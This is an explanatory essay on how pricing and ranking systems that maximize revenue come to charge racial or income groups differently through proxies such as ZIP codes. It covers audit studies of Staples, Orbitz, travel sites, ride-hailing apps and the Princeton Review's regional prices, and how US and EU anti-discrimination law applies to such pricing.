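# How revenue-optimizing systems arrive at discriminatory proxies that no rule forbids

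## How a revenue objective arrives at a discriminatory proxy

Companies use software to set prices, insurance premiums and interest rates, and to choose who sees an advertisement. They usually give the software a commercial goal, such as revenue or clicks, and it learns from past data which choices best serve that goal. Such systems sometimes charge one racial, age or income group more than another. This can happen even if nobody at the company asked for it and the data doesn't record which group each customer belongs to, because the software can use other facts that correlate with group membership, such as a customer's postcode.

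How common this is varies by industry. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, found evidence that some online shops charged people different prices for identical products, but thought most did not yet do so. Insurers started early, and Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, cite a 2015 survey in which 42 percent of property and casualty insurance executives said they already used big data in pricing, underwriting and risk selection.

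The *objective* is the quantity that a company builds or tells a system to maximize. A *constraint* is a limit the system must respect while doing so, such as a maximum price. A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as race, sex or age, on the basis of which the law restricts treating people differently. These traits vary by statute. The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, covers age and the receipt of public assistance but not wealth. A *proxy* is a permitted piece of data that correlates with a protected characteristic, or with wealth, closely enough to stand in for it.

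American and European law both distinguish two kinds of discrimination, and *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) matches their terms. *Disparate treatment*, which Europeans call direct discrimination, means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact*, or indirect discrimination, means applying a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A bank that charges women a higher rate commits disparate treatment. If it charges part-time workers a higher rate, and most part-time workers are women, it may be committing disparate impact discrimination unless it can show a good enough justification.

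Economists use "discrimination" more neutrally. *Price discrimination* is charging customers different prices for the same thing for reasons other than cost, as a cinema does with student tickets. It raises revenue because people differ in their *willingness to pay*, the highest price at which they would still buy. *Price steering* keeps prices the same for everyone but changes what each person sees first. For example, a hotel site might show some visitors more expensive rooms at the top of the page.

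### Two ZIP codes

A hypothetical seller has 100 potential customers in each of two ZIP codes, A and B. Serving a customer costs nothing, so revenue equals profit and no difference in price can reflect a difference in cost. The seller can charge $100 or $120, and its software tries both prices in each ZIP code and counts the sales.

| ZIP code | Buyers at $100 | Revenue at $100 | Buyers at $120 | Revenue at $120 |
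|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $9,000 | 80 | $9,600 |
| B | 90 | $9,000 | 60 | $7,200 |

The break-even point is 75 buyers, since 75 sales at $120 bring in the same $9,000 as 90 sales at $100. A is above that point and B is well below it. The software therefore charges $120 in A and $100 in B, and the seller takes in $18,600. The best single price, $100, would have brought in $18,000.

The seller's data doesn't show that members of a protected group, say a racial minority, make up 60 of the 100 people in A and 20 of the 100 in B. Of the group's 80 members, 60 live in A, so 75% get the high price. Of the 120 other customers, 40 live in A, so 33% get the high price. The average offer is $115 for a member of the group and about $106.67 for anyone else.

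If the seller told the engineers to delete race from the data, they would find none to delete. The software used only ZIP codes, prices and sales, and it would set the same prices again. The gap arises because people in A are more willing to pay $120 and the group lives mostly in A. If the group lived mostly in B, it would get the lower price more often than everyone else. The revenue calculation has no term for who pays, so a seller who wants equal offers has to add that constraint, which in this case means going back to $100 everywhere and giving up $600.

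Actuaries can write down exactly how the missing trait gets back in. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, use the term "unawareness price" for a price that an insurer computes without the sensitive trait. For a trait with a few possible values it comes to

μ(X) = Σ μ(X, d) · P(d | X), with the sum running over the groups d.

Here X is the permitted data, μ(X, d) is the expected outcome for people with that data who belong to group d, and P(d | X) is the share of group d among everyone with that data. The outcome is a claim for an insurer and a sale at $120 for the seller. Deleting d from the inputs does not change P(d | X).

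Suppose that 90% of the group's members buy at either price, wherever they live, while among other customers the share who buy at $120 is 65% in A and 52.5% in B. The overall share who buy at $120 is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 65% = 80% in A and 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 52.5% = 60% in B, as in the table. If the group had made up only 20% of A as well, 70 people there would have bought at $120, and the price would have stayed at $100. On these assumptions, A gets the higher price because more of its residents belong to the group.

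But the table would look the same if people within each ZIP code behaved alike, whatever their group, and A had no rival shop nearby. The prices, the revenue, and the 75% and 33% would not change.

Prince and Schwarcz, both law professors, would treat the two stories as different in kind. They reserve "proxy discrimination" for cases where a neutral practice is useful to the firm at least partly because of its link to the protected group. They class other neutral practices that disproportionately harm the group as ordinary disparate impact. Their test is to add the protected trait to the model and check whether the supposed proxy still predicts anything. In the story about who lives in A, a seller who knew each customer's group would charge members $120 and everyone else $100, and could ignore ZIP codes. In the story about the missing rival, the seller would still price by ZIP code and have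 no use for the group. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares this definition with several competitors and concludes that no single clear definition exists. One practical argument for the broader usage, which counts the ZIP code as a proxy in both stories, is that someone with only the sales table cannot tell the stories apart.

### What "no rule forbids it" can mean

The seller may or may not have broken the law. When people say that no rule forbids such a pattern, they may mean any of three situations, which call for different remedies.

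In some markets no rule covers the conduct. In the United States, Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination only in listed types of places open to the public. The United States Code's *Public Accommodations* (2023) names hotels, restaurants, gas stations and places of entertainment, and the law covers an ordinary shop only if the shop shares premises with one of these. Title II also leaves out sex and age. *The Customer Caste*, a law review article on race discrimination by businesses, points to other laws that fill part of the gap, including state and local laws and an 1866 statute that gives all citizens the same right as white citizens to purchase property. But a claim under the 1866 statute requires proof of intentional discrimination, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), and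 the seller with two ZIP codes did not intend to discriminate by race. The European Union's main directives ban race and sex discrimination in the sale of goods and services, but the one on age applies only to employment.

A New York State Senate bill stated that nothing then prohibited companies from using personal or protected data to set prices. *New York moves to outlaw algorithm-based personalised pricing* (Vimal, 2026) reported that the state's lawmakers passed a ban in June 2026 on personalized pricing, in which a company sets prices using data about the individual customer.

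A rule may also bar certain inputs without restricting the outcome. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the European ban on using gender as a rating factor in insurance. An insurer that obeys the ban can still use facts correlated with gender. European law also restricts indirect discrimination, but an insurer accused of it can offer a justification. American credit rules moved toward this approach in 2026. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to cover neutral lending practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Since July 21, it has covered neutral criteria only where they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting people on that basis. NCLC, an advocacy group that opposes the change, quotes both versions. It is also helping to challenge the new version in a suit that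 two organizations filed in October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

The ZIP code example suggests why input bans have limited effect, and most of the research supports this. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, expect banning explicit use of a trait to have little effect where many other variables can stand in for it. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, found in a simulation on real mortgage data that restricting the inputs can do little to narrow price gaps between groups and can even widen them. European courts address some proxies by treating a criterion as direct discrimination if it is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, as the EU's Court of Justice held of pregnancy and sex. Few postcodes will meet that test. In ZIP code A, for example, 40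 of the 100 people charged the high price are outside the group.

In the third situation, a rule covers the outcome, but nobody checks for violations. The American Fair Housing Act, for example, still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, but a borrower sees one offer and doesn't know what the neighbors were offered. Zuiderveen Borgesius counts this invisibility among the main weaknesses of discrimination law as applied to algorithms. The company may not know about the disparity either. An insurer barred from collecting data on race can't directly compare its prices by race, which is why Prince and Schwarcz would allow or even require firms to collect such data.

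Goel (2025) used an American lending platform's own records on about 80,000 personal loans, which it had priced with a model that excluded race and gender. Loans to men and to Black borrowers still earned less than loans to other people, which suggests that those two groups had been getting relatively favorable prices. Part of the cause was that the model overestimated the risk of lending to women. No one could have determined the size or even the direction of these differences from the list of permitted inputs.

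### Proxies that people choose and proxies that software learns

People used proxies long before software did. The standard example is redlining, in which many banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black areas after American laws barred them from discriminating by race. Prince and Schwarcz describe this as deliberate, saying that the firms wanted fewer Black customers and used geography to claim they were obeying the law. According to studies they cite, redlining was also inaccurate as risk assessment.

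A person can also choose a proxy only to make money. A manager who looked at the table for A and B could set the same two prices by hand, with the same effect on the group and no thought of race. American courts have had to distinguish this motive from the redliner's. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), an employer had fired a man because his pension was about to vest. Years of service correlate with age, but the Supreme Court held that the two are distinct and that firing someone over a pension is not in itself age discrimination. That holding would not apply if the employer had picked out people near their pensions because it assumed they were old.

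A system can learn a discriminatory proxy without anyone choosing the variable for its effect. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a lender whose training data contain nothing about skin color. The system learns that people from one postcode tended to default, and uses the postcode to predict default. If the postcode also correlates with skin color, so does the forecast. But such data may be relevant to the decision, so removing them can make the forecasts less accurate.

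Prince and Schwarcz use a hypothetical example to illustrate the difference between proxy discrimination and ordinary disparate impact. A life insurer tells its software to minimize future claims. The software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for better access to genetic tests for cancer risk, because members are more likely to come from families with the relevant genes. The insurer might never notice that the formula used group membership, or might notice but not understand why it predicted claims. Weerts and colleagues add that the link to a protected trait sometimes appears only when several features are combined, in which case inspecting the features one at a time will miss it.

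If a manager chose ZIP codes, the company can ask why and stop using them, but if software found them, removing them from the data may just lead the next model to a less obvious proxy. Prince and Schwarcz call this result "virtually inevitable" where the forbidden trait itself predicts the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. They are less worried where the trait only stands in for something measurable, because better data can then replace it. That seems right for the narrow kind of proxy discrimination they describe, but it is less reassuring for prices. Suppose people in A accept $120 because the seller has no competitor nearby. The seller could replace ZIP codes with each customer's distance from the nearest competitor, and the group would still pay more because it would still live far from one.

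An intent test, like the one now in Regulation B, catches a lender who redlines deliberately. It is harder to apply to a manager who only wanted revenue, and harder still to apply to a formula that no person designed.

### What an audit study can show

In an *audit study*, researchers test a system from outside by giving it inputs that differ in only one respect and comparing the outputs. Tschantz distinguishes a proxy's capacity from its use. A ZIP code has the capacity to stand in for race if one can guess race from it, and census figures are enough to establish that. Whether a system uses the ZIP code is a causal question, which an audit answers directly. In such an audit, two otherwise identical shoppers, one in A and one in B, would get prices $20 apart.

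An auditor who kept the shoppers in A and varied only their race would find no difference in price, and might clear the seller. Tschantz distinguishes between intervening and conditioning. Intervening on race means changing it while everything else about the shopper stays fixed, which here has no effect on the price. Conditioning on race means sorting the real customers by race and comparing them as they are, with their actual addresses, which gives 75% against 33%. An audit of prices therefore can't measure disparate impact unless it is joined to data on who lives where. The audit alone also can't establish what objective the company set, whether costs differ between the places, or whether anyone intended the result. It covers only the part of the system that the auditors can reach, which may exclude some discounts. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a shop that advertises one price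 on its website and emails each customer a different discount coupon.

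## Price steering on retail and travel sites

### Staples and Orbitz in 2012

In 2012, *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested the website of Staples, an American office supply chain. According to WORLD's *Only deal in town*, they simulated visits from more than 42,000 ZIP codes and checked the price of the same stapler from each. Some visitors saw $15.79 and others $14.29. Across several Staples products, prices differed by about 8 percent on average. VentureBeat reported that the biggest factor was distance to a competitor, and that Staples gave discounts to customers within 20 miles of a rival store such as OfficeMax. Areas with few such stores were often less wealthy, so poorer customers tended to see the higher price.

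This resembles the version of the two-ZIP-code example in which A has no rival shop nearby. According to *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*, a summary by the journalists' organization IRE, the companies in the investigation replied that their online prices mirrored adjustments in physical stores and reflected the cost of doing business in different places. Cost doesn't obviously explain a discount that depends on the distance to OfficeMax, though rival stores cluster in dense areas where delivery may also be cheaper.

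The travel site Orbitz changed the order in which it listed hotels, but not their prices. Mattioli, in *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels*, reported in June 2012 that Orbitz had found Mac users spending $20 to $30 more a night than PC users, with an average booking of around $100 a night. Orbitz began using this finding in its rankings. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s tests, the hotels on a Mac user's first page were about 11 percent more expensive in Miami Beach and 13 percent more expensive in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Mac and PC users got the same results in Las Vegas, Orlando, Philadelphia and Boston. Owning a Mac was a plausible proxy for wealth. Mattioli cites an estimate that Mac owners had an average household income of $98,560, compared with $74,452 for PC owners.

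Orbitz's chief executive, Barney Harford, told ABC News that the idea of charging more for the same hotel based on the customer's computer was "nonsense". He said the computer was one of many factors that helped Orbitz show people the most relevant hotels. Executives also pointed out that customers could sort by price. But the default order matters, because by Harford's own figures, quoted in Justia Verdict's *The Orbitz Controversy* (2012), half of customers booked one of the first five hotels they saw, and a quarter booked the first.

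Orbitz later said the practice was a month-long experiment that it had ended, according to Dwoskin's (2014) *Why You Can’t Trust You’re Getting the Best Deal Online*. Dwoskin also writes that Orbitz had "charged" Mac users up to 30 percent more, which is not what the *Journal* first reported. The 30 percent was how much more Mac users spent, and Orbitz measured it before changing their results.

### Separating personalization from noise

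Two people who run the same search can see different results for reasons unrelated to either of them. An item may sell out between the two searches, or the site may send the searches to data centers whose records don't quite match. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak, Soeller and colleagues at Northeastern University designed their audit to account for such differences. They studied ten large retailers, including Walmart, Sears and Home Depot, and six sites that sell hotel rooms or car rentals.

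Researchers recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $1 to run 20 searches per site. Participants used their own browsers, which sent the sites any cookies (small files that let a site recognize a returning visitor) already stored there.

Each search went through a server that the researchers controlled, which sent the site two more copies of the query from browsers with no cookies. One copy was the comparison and the other the control. All three searches reached the site at the same moment from the same internet address.

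Because the two clean browsers were identical, any difference between their results was noise. The researchers compared the real user's results with those from one clean browser. Suppose the two clean browsers disagree on 0.2 percent of prices, while the user and the clean browser disagree on 1.2 percent. Something about the user then accounts for about one percentage point. The method gives only this overall rate, and can't establish whether any particular price difference was personalization or noise. Hannak and colleagues note that the two earlier audits that inspired theirs had no duplicate accounts of this kind.

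Price differences were simple to measure: the researchers counted the products whose price differed and recorded by how much. Rankings needed three measures. The *Jaccard index* is the number of products that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on either, so it equals 1 if the lists contain the same products. *Kendall's τ* compares their order, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Neither takes any account of price, so the team adapted a third measure from research on search engines, called *normalized discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG). It starts from a score for the page,

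DCG = p₁ + Σ pᵢ / log₂(i), with the sum running from the second position to the last,

where pᵢ is the price of the product in position i. Dividing by the score of the most expensive possible ordering gives the nDCG, which is higher when expensive products sit nearer the top. If three hotels cost $300, $200 and $100, listing the most expensive first gives 300 + 200 + 63 = 563. Listing the cheapest first gives 100 + 200 + 189 = 489, for an nDCG of 0.87. The researchers called a difference steering when one user's page scored higher than another's by more than noise could explain.

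### What the audit found

The recruited users saw personalization on four retailers and five travel sites. On most sites, fewer than 0.5 percent of products showed a price difference. Where prices differed, the real users got the higher price on average, sometimes by hundreds of dollars. One hotel room was listed at $633 for a real user and $565 in both clean browsers. Sears was an exception in its ranking, placing cheaper products nearer the top for real users. Many of the same people got altered results on several sites, which suggests that the sites were responding to something these people had in common, but the researchers couldn't identify it.

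To look for causes, they created fake accounts that differed in one feature at a time: the browser, the operating system, whether the user had logged in, or the user's past clicks or bookings. Each set again included two identical accounts. In most of these experiments, they found no steering or price discrimination. The table lists the exceptions, along with some reorderings that had no clear link to price.

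| Site | What set off the change | Effect on prices | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets, Orbitz | Logging in | About $12 lower on about 5% of hotels | Small changes unrelated to price |
| Travelocity | Using Safari on an Apple mobile device | About $15 lower on about 5% of hotels | New order, but no steering |
| Expedia, Hotels.com | Random assignment | None found | Some groups saw pricier hotels first |
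| Priceline | Clicking on or booking cheap rooms | None found | New order, unrelated to price |
| Home Depot | Using a phone | About $0.41 higher on about 6% of products, Android only | Pricier products on phones |

A customer who hadn't logged in to Cheaptickets or Orbitz paid about $12 a night more at the affected hotels. Both sites labeled the lower rate "Members Only", whereas Travelocity gave no sign of its discount. These effects are small when averaged over a whole site. A discount of $15 on 5 percent of hotels averages 75 cents per hotel. Science News (2014) corrected an article that had presented the $15 as an average. Orbitz told Dwoskin that its hotel partners set some of the deals, and compared them to a flash sale in a Kmart store.

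Home Depot showed the largest gap. Science News reported that in one test, desktop users saw products averaging $120 and phone users saw products averaging $230. A company spokesman told Dwoskin that Home Depot wasn't "intentionally steering search results". Hannak and colleagues accept that the cause may have been a separately built mobile site, though phone users would still have seen more expensive products.

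The booking-history experiment came closest to testing whether sites respond to willingness to pay. Every night for a week, the researchers used some accounts to reserve expensive rooms, averaging $329 a night, and others to reserve cheap ones, averaging $108. They reported no site that then raised prices for the accounts with expensive bookings or steered them toward more expensive hotels. A week of bookings may have been too little to reveal much about a customer.

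### How a split test finds out who will pay more

The researchers suspected that Expedia was sorting visitors into groups at random and using cookies to remember who was in which, because the control account and its twin never got matching results. Two accounts using Chrome saw different hotels, while one of them matched an account using Firefox exactly. To test this, the researchers looked at an account that deleted its cookies after every search. It moved between groups, landing in one 62 percent of the time, a second 21 percent and a third 9 percent. Visitors in the first two groups saw more expensive hotels near the top than visitors in the third. Dwoskin gives an example in which one group's listings averaged $187 a night and another's averaged $17 less.

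This is a *split test*, or A/B test, in which a company shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compares what they do. Expedia confirmed that it ran such tests and told Dwoskin that the tests showed which features customers "appreciate most". Christo Wilson, who led the Northeastern study, suggested to Science News that the tests may also show whether people who see expensive hotels first then book more expensive ones.

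Orbitz's booking records in 2012 couldn't settle that question. They showed that Mac users chose pricier hotels, but not whether a pricier list would make them spend more or drive them away. A split test can, because only chance determines who sees which list. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 Mac users and 1,000 PC users see each version:

| Visitors | Cheaper hotels first | Pricier hotels first |
|---|---|---|
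| Mac users | 100 bookings at $150 = $15,000 | 90 bookings at $180 = $16,200 |
| PC users | 100 bookings at $150 = $15,000 | 70 bookings at $180 = $12,600 |
| All | $30,000 | $28,800 |

A site that had to show everyone the same list would put the cheaper hotels first. If it can vary the list by type of computer, it earns $31,200 by putting the pricier hotels first for Mac users only. Software that predicts revenue for each visitor could look for similar differences between visitors using any other fact in the site's records. Orbitz already considered visitors' locations and which website had sent them.

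The test is fair in one sense, because random assignment gives every racial and income group the same chance of seeing the expensive list. A proxy enters only when the company uses the results to decide which customers see which list. Hannak and colleagues found no evidence that Expedia or Hotels.com had done this.

### Race, income and the objective

The audit did not tie any of these differences to race or income. The researchers surveyed the recruited users about their accounts and past purchases on each site, and the fake accounts had no race or income to vary. They also kept location constant by sending every search from Boston. According to Dwoskin, they did this because a retailer's costs can differ by region. This made the comparisons cleaner, but it meant the audit could not test the effect of location, the kind of proxy that had mattered at Staples.

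The researchers couldn't see what the sites were maximizing. A hotel site might rank hotels by the revenue it expects from each visitor, or by a prediction of what the visitor prefers. If Mac users prefer four-star hotels, both objectives could produce the same page. The researchers also say they can't rule out personalization on the sites where they found none, because those sites may respond to features they didn't test.

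Most of what Hannak and colleagues found was legal. The Robinson–Patman Act of 1936, the main American statute on price discrimination, applies to manufacturers and distributors. The researchers thought it unclear whether a shop could lawfully target a protected group with higher prices.

### Newer audits of travel and ride-hailing

In *Your Browsing History May Cost You* (2023), Karan, Balepur and Sundaram tested whether browsing elsewhere on the web affects the prices people see on Kayak, a site that collects flight and hotel offers from many sellers. The fake accounts of 2014 hadn't tested this. The researchers used nine automated profiles, defined by the websites each had visited, and compared the prices that the same seller offered them for the same flight or room at the same time. Chance alone produced an average difference of $0.44 for flights and $0.09 for hotels. Compared with the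 best-treated profile, others could expect to pay up to $6 more for a flight and $3 more for a hotel. The profile with no browsing history got the best flight prices on average, but some others got better hotel prices, so clearing one's cookies isn't a reliable way to save money. The researchers didn't test for demographic bias.

Ride-hailing is harder to audit because fares change from minute to minute. In March and April 2026, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares for Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, generally pricing identical trips within six minutes of one another. On the 30 routes they priced without taking the ride, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4 percent, somewhat less than the roughly 50 percent Consumer Reports (2026) gave in a June press release. In one Atlanta test, 37 volunteers priced the same five-mile Lyft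 ride within the same minute. Most saw a starting fare of either about $12.93 or $14.99. After discounts, fares ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

Uber and Lyft both disputed the method. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Same rides, different prices* (2026) reported that Uber said most of the differences were under 10%, and that Lyft said many people checking one route at once looks like a surge in demand. Wilson, whom Consumer Reports consulted, doubted that a few dozen people could have had so large an effect. But the test didn't control for driver supply, routing or the precision of each phone's location, and it compared volunteers with one another instead of with identical twin accounts. Either a split test or a single price update partway through that minute would produce the two tight clusters of fares in Atlanta.

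The evidence of personalization is stronger for discounts, because Uber and Lyft both acknowledge using personal data for promotions. They say they don't use it to set base fares, and Consumer Reports doesn't dispute this. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found that the share of Lyft rides with an advertised discount rose from 1.9 percent in 2023 to 21.25 percent in 2025.

None of this shows what objective the fares were set to meet. An audit of Uber in Britain, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), found that passengers paid more after the company introduced dynamic pricing and that drivers were no better off. Those results are consistent with a system designed to raise Uber's own revenue, but they don't prove that Uber designed one.

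Consumer Reports cites an earlier Chicago study that found higher Uber and Lyft fares on trips tied to lower-income and nonwhite neighborhoods. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on neighborhood demographics. Such data can show that fares are higher where more nonwhite people live, but not whether a nonwhite rider pays more than a white rider for the same trip.

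## The Princeton Review's prices by ZIP code

The Princeton Review, an American company that prepares students for college admissions tests, used to ask website visitors for a ZIP code before showing a price for online tutoring. In 2015 Christian Haigh, a Harvard undergraduate, was researching location-based pricing as part of a class. According to ProPublica's *The Tiger Mom Tax* (2015), Haigh first checked hotel room prices, found little, and turned to sites that required a ZIP code.

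### Trying every ZIP code

The web address of each price page ended in the customer's ZIP code, so changing those five digits brought up the price for another area. On August 8 and 9, 2015, Vafa, Haigh and colleagues ran a program that did this for all 32,989 ZIP codes on a list from the 2010 census (*Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, 2015). They collected prices for the cheapest package with a live tutor, which offered 24 hours of SAT preparation.

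| Package price | Price per hour | ZIP codes | Share of ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,760 | $115 | 24,492 | 74.2% |
| $3,000 | $125 | 5,971 | 18.1% |
| $3,240 | $135 | 2,526 | 7.7% |

The price seemed to depend only on ZIP code, and the list of ZIP codes is known, so the students could recover the whole price list instead of estimating it from a sample. Unlike Hannak and colleagues, they didn't run identical queries at the same time to measure noise. But an earlier run in March gave consistent results, and noise is unlikely to have put every ZIP code in New Jersey, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont at the top price. The method would fail on a site that sets prices from browsing history or dozens of facts at once, because nobody could try every combination.

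In 31 states, every ZIP code got the lowest price. Only New York had all three prices. The prices followed wealth loosely at best. Greenwich, Connecticut, where the median household income was $130,075, got the middle price, while New York City generally got the highest. The students wrote that they didn't know why the prices differed.

### Joining the prices to the census

Reporters at ProPublica improved the students' program and collected the prices again. *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting* (Larson, Mattu and Angwin, 2015) describes their analysis of the most expensive package, Premier, which cost $6,600, $7,200, $7,800 or $8,400 depending on the ZIP code. The reporters matched the ZIP codes to the Census Bureau's nearest equivalent areas and looked up each area's racial makeup, median household income and level of education. They left out 6,252 of the 33,144 areas because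 the census figures were missing or too imprecise.

Asian residents turned out to be 1.8 times as likely as other residents to live in an area with one of the three higher prices. This number is a *risk ratio*, the rate in one group divided by the rate in another. If *p* is the Asian share of the whole population and *a* is the Asian share of the population in the higher-priced areas, then

risk ratio = (a / p) ÷ ((1 − a) / (1 − p)).

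ProPublica gives *p* as 4.9 percent and *a* as more than 8 percent. If *a* is 8.5 percent, for example, the ratio is 1.73 ÷ 0.96, or 1.8. So the ratio can be nearly two even when more than nine in ten residents of the higher-priced areas are not Asian. The highest price was only 27 percent above the lowest, so the ratio doesn't mean that Asian customers paid nearly twice as much.

The reporters compared areas with a median household income above $73,632, one standard deviation above the average area, with all the others. People in the richer areas were 2.05 times as likely to face a higher price, so Asian residents might have seen higher prices only because they lived in richer areas. To check, the reporters split the areas at the national median income of $53,046 and calculated the Asian risk ratio in each half. It was 2.2 in the poorer half and 1.4 in the richer half, so income doesn't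 explain the whole gap. ProPublica's article says the 1.8 figure holds "regardless of income", but 1.8 is the unadjusted overall ratio.

The reporters also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a higher price while holding the other factors in the model constant. With race and education held constant, richer areas still had higher odds of a higher price. Areas with a larger Asian share did too. But the reporters list only race, income and education among their census data. They had no measure of local tutor pay or the number of local competitors, the two things the company says it uses to set prices.

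Another difficulty is that the company set prices for large regions, some spanning several states. The regression covered nearly 27,000 areas, but their prices came from far fewer decisions. If a company charges more in a few big metropolitan regions, and Asian Americans happen to live in those regions, thousands of ZIP codes will show the pattern. Larson and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving out New York City, where everyone got the top price, and their results held. But much of California also shared a single higher price.

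The same difficulty affects a pair of Texas ZIP codes with similar incomes in ProPublica's *When Algorithms Decide What You Pay* (2016). The Premier course cost $7,200 in 77072, a Houston ZIP code with a relatively large Asian population, and $6,600 in 75203, a Dallas ZIP code with almost no Asian residents. The comparison doesn't control for city. Wealthy parts of Dallas also got the $6,600 price, and Larson and colleagues list Houston as a whole among the higher-priced places, so the price would probably have been $7,200 even in a Houston ZIP code with no Asian residents.

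Flushing, Queens, is an example of who can be charged a high regional price. The Princeton Review charged $8,400 for the course in one ZIP code there, where 70.5 percent of residents were Asian and the median household income was $41,884. It charged the same price everywhere in New York City.

All of these figures describe everyone who lives in an area, but few households anywhere spend $6,600 on tutoring for a test, and those that do may differ from their neighbors in income and ethnicity. The Princeton Review's sales records, unlike census data, could show whether its Asian customers paid more on average than its other customers. Within any one ZIP code, families of every race saw the same price.

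### Local tutors and local competition

The Princeton Review said that its prices reflected the cost of doing business in each region and the "competitive attributes of the given market". In the statement printed in Business Insider's *The Princeton Review's pricing method has a terrible impact on Asians*, it added that the higher-priced areas also had more journalists, Democratic voters and financial workers than the rest of the country. It objected to calling such incidental differences discrimination.

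Vafa and colleagues argued that because the service was online, it drew on the same tutors wherever the student lived, so its costs should not depend on location. A company spokesperson disputed the premise, telling Business Insider that 95 percent of its tutoring took place in person and that it matched the remaining students with local tutors in case they wanted to meet. The Princeton Review's *Pricing FAQs* states that its online courses without an instructor cost the same across the country. One would expect this if tutors' pay accounted for the regional differences.

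The fact that the lessons were online does not rule out the cost defense, but the defense is incomplete. The company gave no figures for tutors' pay, so outsiders cannot check whether a New York tutor costs enough to explain an extra $1,800. The company also chose to hire locally, though a tutor in Omaha could teach a student in Flushing who only wants lessons by video. It cited competition as well as cost. To the extent that families paid more because they had fewer alternatives, this was price discrimination, as in the version of the two-ZIP-code example with no rival shop nearby.

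The point about journalists and Democrats is fair regarding intent, because any regional price will correlate with dozens of traits, and a correlation with one of them is poor evidence that the company was targeting it. But the gap for Asian residents is just as large whatever the intent, and discrimination law treats ethnicity differently from a job in journalism. In its FAQ, the company answers "No" to whether certain groups pay more for tutoring, on the ground that only geography enters the price, but this describes the inputs to the price rather than the outcome ProPublica measured.

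People appear to have drawn the pricing regions. The company said it priced whole cities, regions or states and that an algorithm did not determine the prices. The map mostly fits this account. San Diego had the lowest price while much of the rest of California had a higher one, and software that tuned prices to each neighborhood would probably not have given the richest parts of Dallas the lowest price. One exception is Binghamton, New York, where two ZIP codes got the lowest price for the students' package and two others got the middle one. A carelessly drawn boundary could explain that difference.

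Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests, as a possibility, that the company tested prices in different areas and raised them where customers kept buying. The case is evidence that a company pursuing ordinary commercial aims can choose a proxy by hand, but it isn't evidence about machine learning, even though ProPublica included it in a series about black-box algorithms.

### Why American law left it alone

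ProPublica reported that the price differences were legal. American law bans unintentional racial discrimination in some fields, including housing and employment, but tutoring isn't one of them. *Big Data and Differential Pricing*, which the White House published in February 2015, singled out employment, insurance and credit as the areas where differential pricing might break existing law. Whether disparate impact doctrine applies depends on the kind of service, so ProPublica went too far when it added that the doctrine "does not apply to the online world." A landlord who advertises online, for example, is still subject to housing law.

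The public accommodations laws wouldn't have helped much either. Title II doesn't list tutoring companies among the businesses it covers, and *The Customer Caste* points out that even a successful plaintiff under Title II can't recover damages. The 1866 statute allows damages and applies to contracts with any business, but it requires proof of intent. Most courts have also read both laws as permitting a business to treat customers unequally as long as it serves them. New York's 2026 ban on personalized pricing may not cover a price that applies to a whole region.

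### How European law might treat it

The European Union's Racial Equality Directive (*Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, 2000) covers education as well as goods and services sold to the public. A company can justify indirect discrimination under the directive only by showing that the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The closest precedent is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a company that hung its electricity meters six to seven meters above the ground in mainly Roma districts, where customers couldn't read them, and below two meters elsewhere. The company said it wanted to stop tampering. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination, which requires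 neither intent nor a serious disadvantage. The woman who complained wasn't Roma, but the court held that the directive protected her anyway, and by the same reasoning a white family in Flushing might have a claim.

Nothing published suggests that The Princeton Review chose its regions because of who lived there, so a claim would have to rest on indirect discrimination. One difficulty would be showing that the disadvantage fell on Asian customers in particular. In *CHEZ* the company mounted meters high up only in majority-Roma districts, whereas Asian residents were a small minority in the higher-priced areas. But the court asked whether the practice affected Roma "in considerably greater proportions", and a ratio of 1.8 may meet that test. The breadth of the census category "Asian" would not necessarily defeat the claim, because the disadvantage need not affect only one ethnic origin, according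 to the court's press release on a Danish housing case, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025).

The directive lets national courts accept statistics as evidence, and once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove there was none. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks consumers would struggle to obtain such statistics. Joining a full price list to census data is one way to get them, at least where a site reveals its prices so readily.

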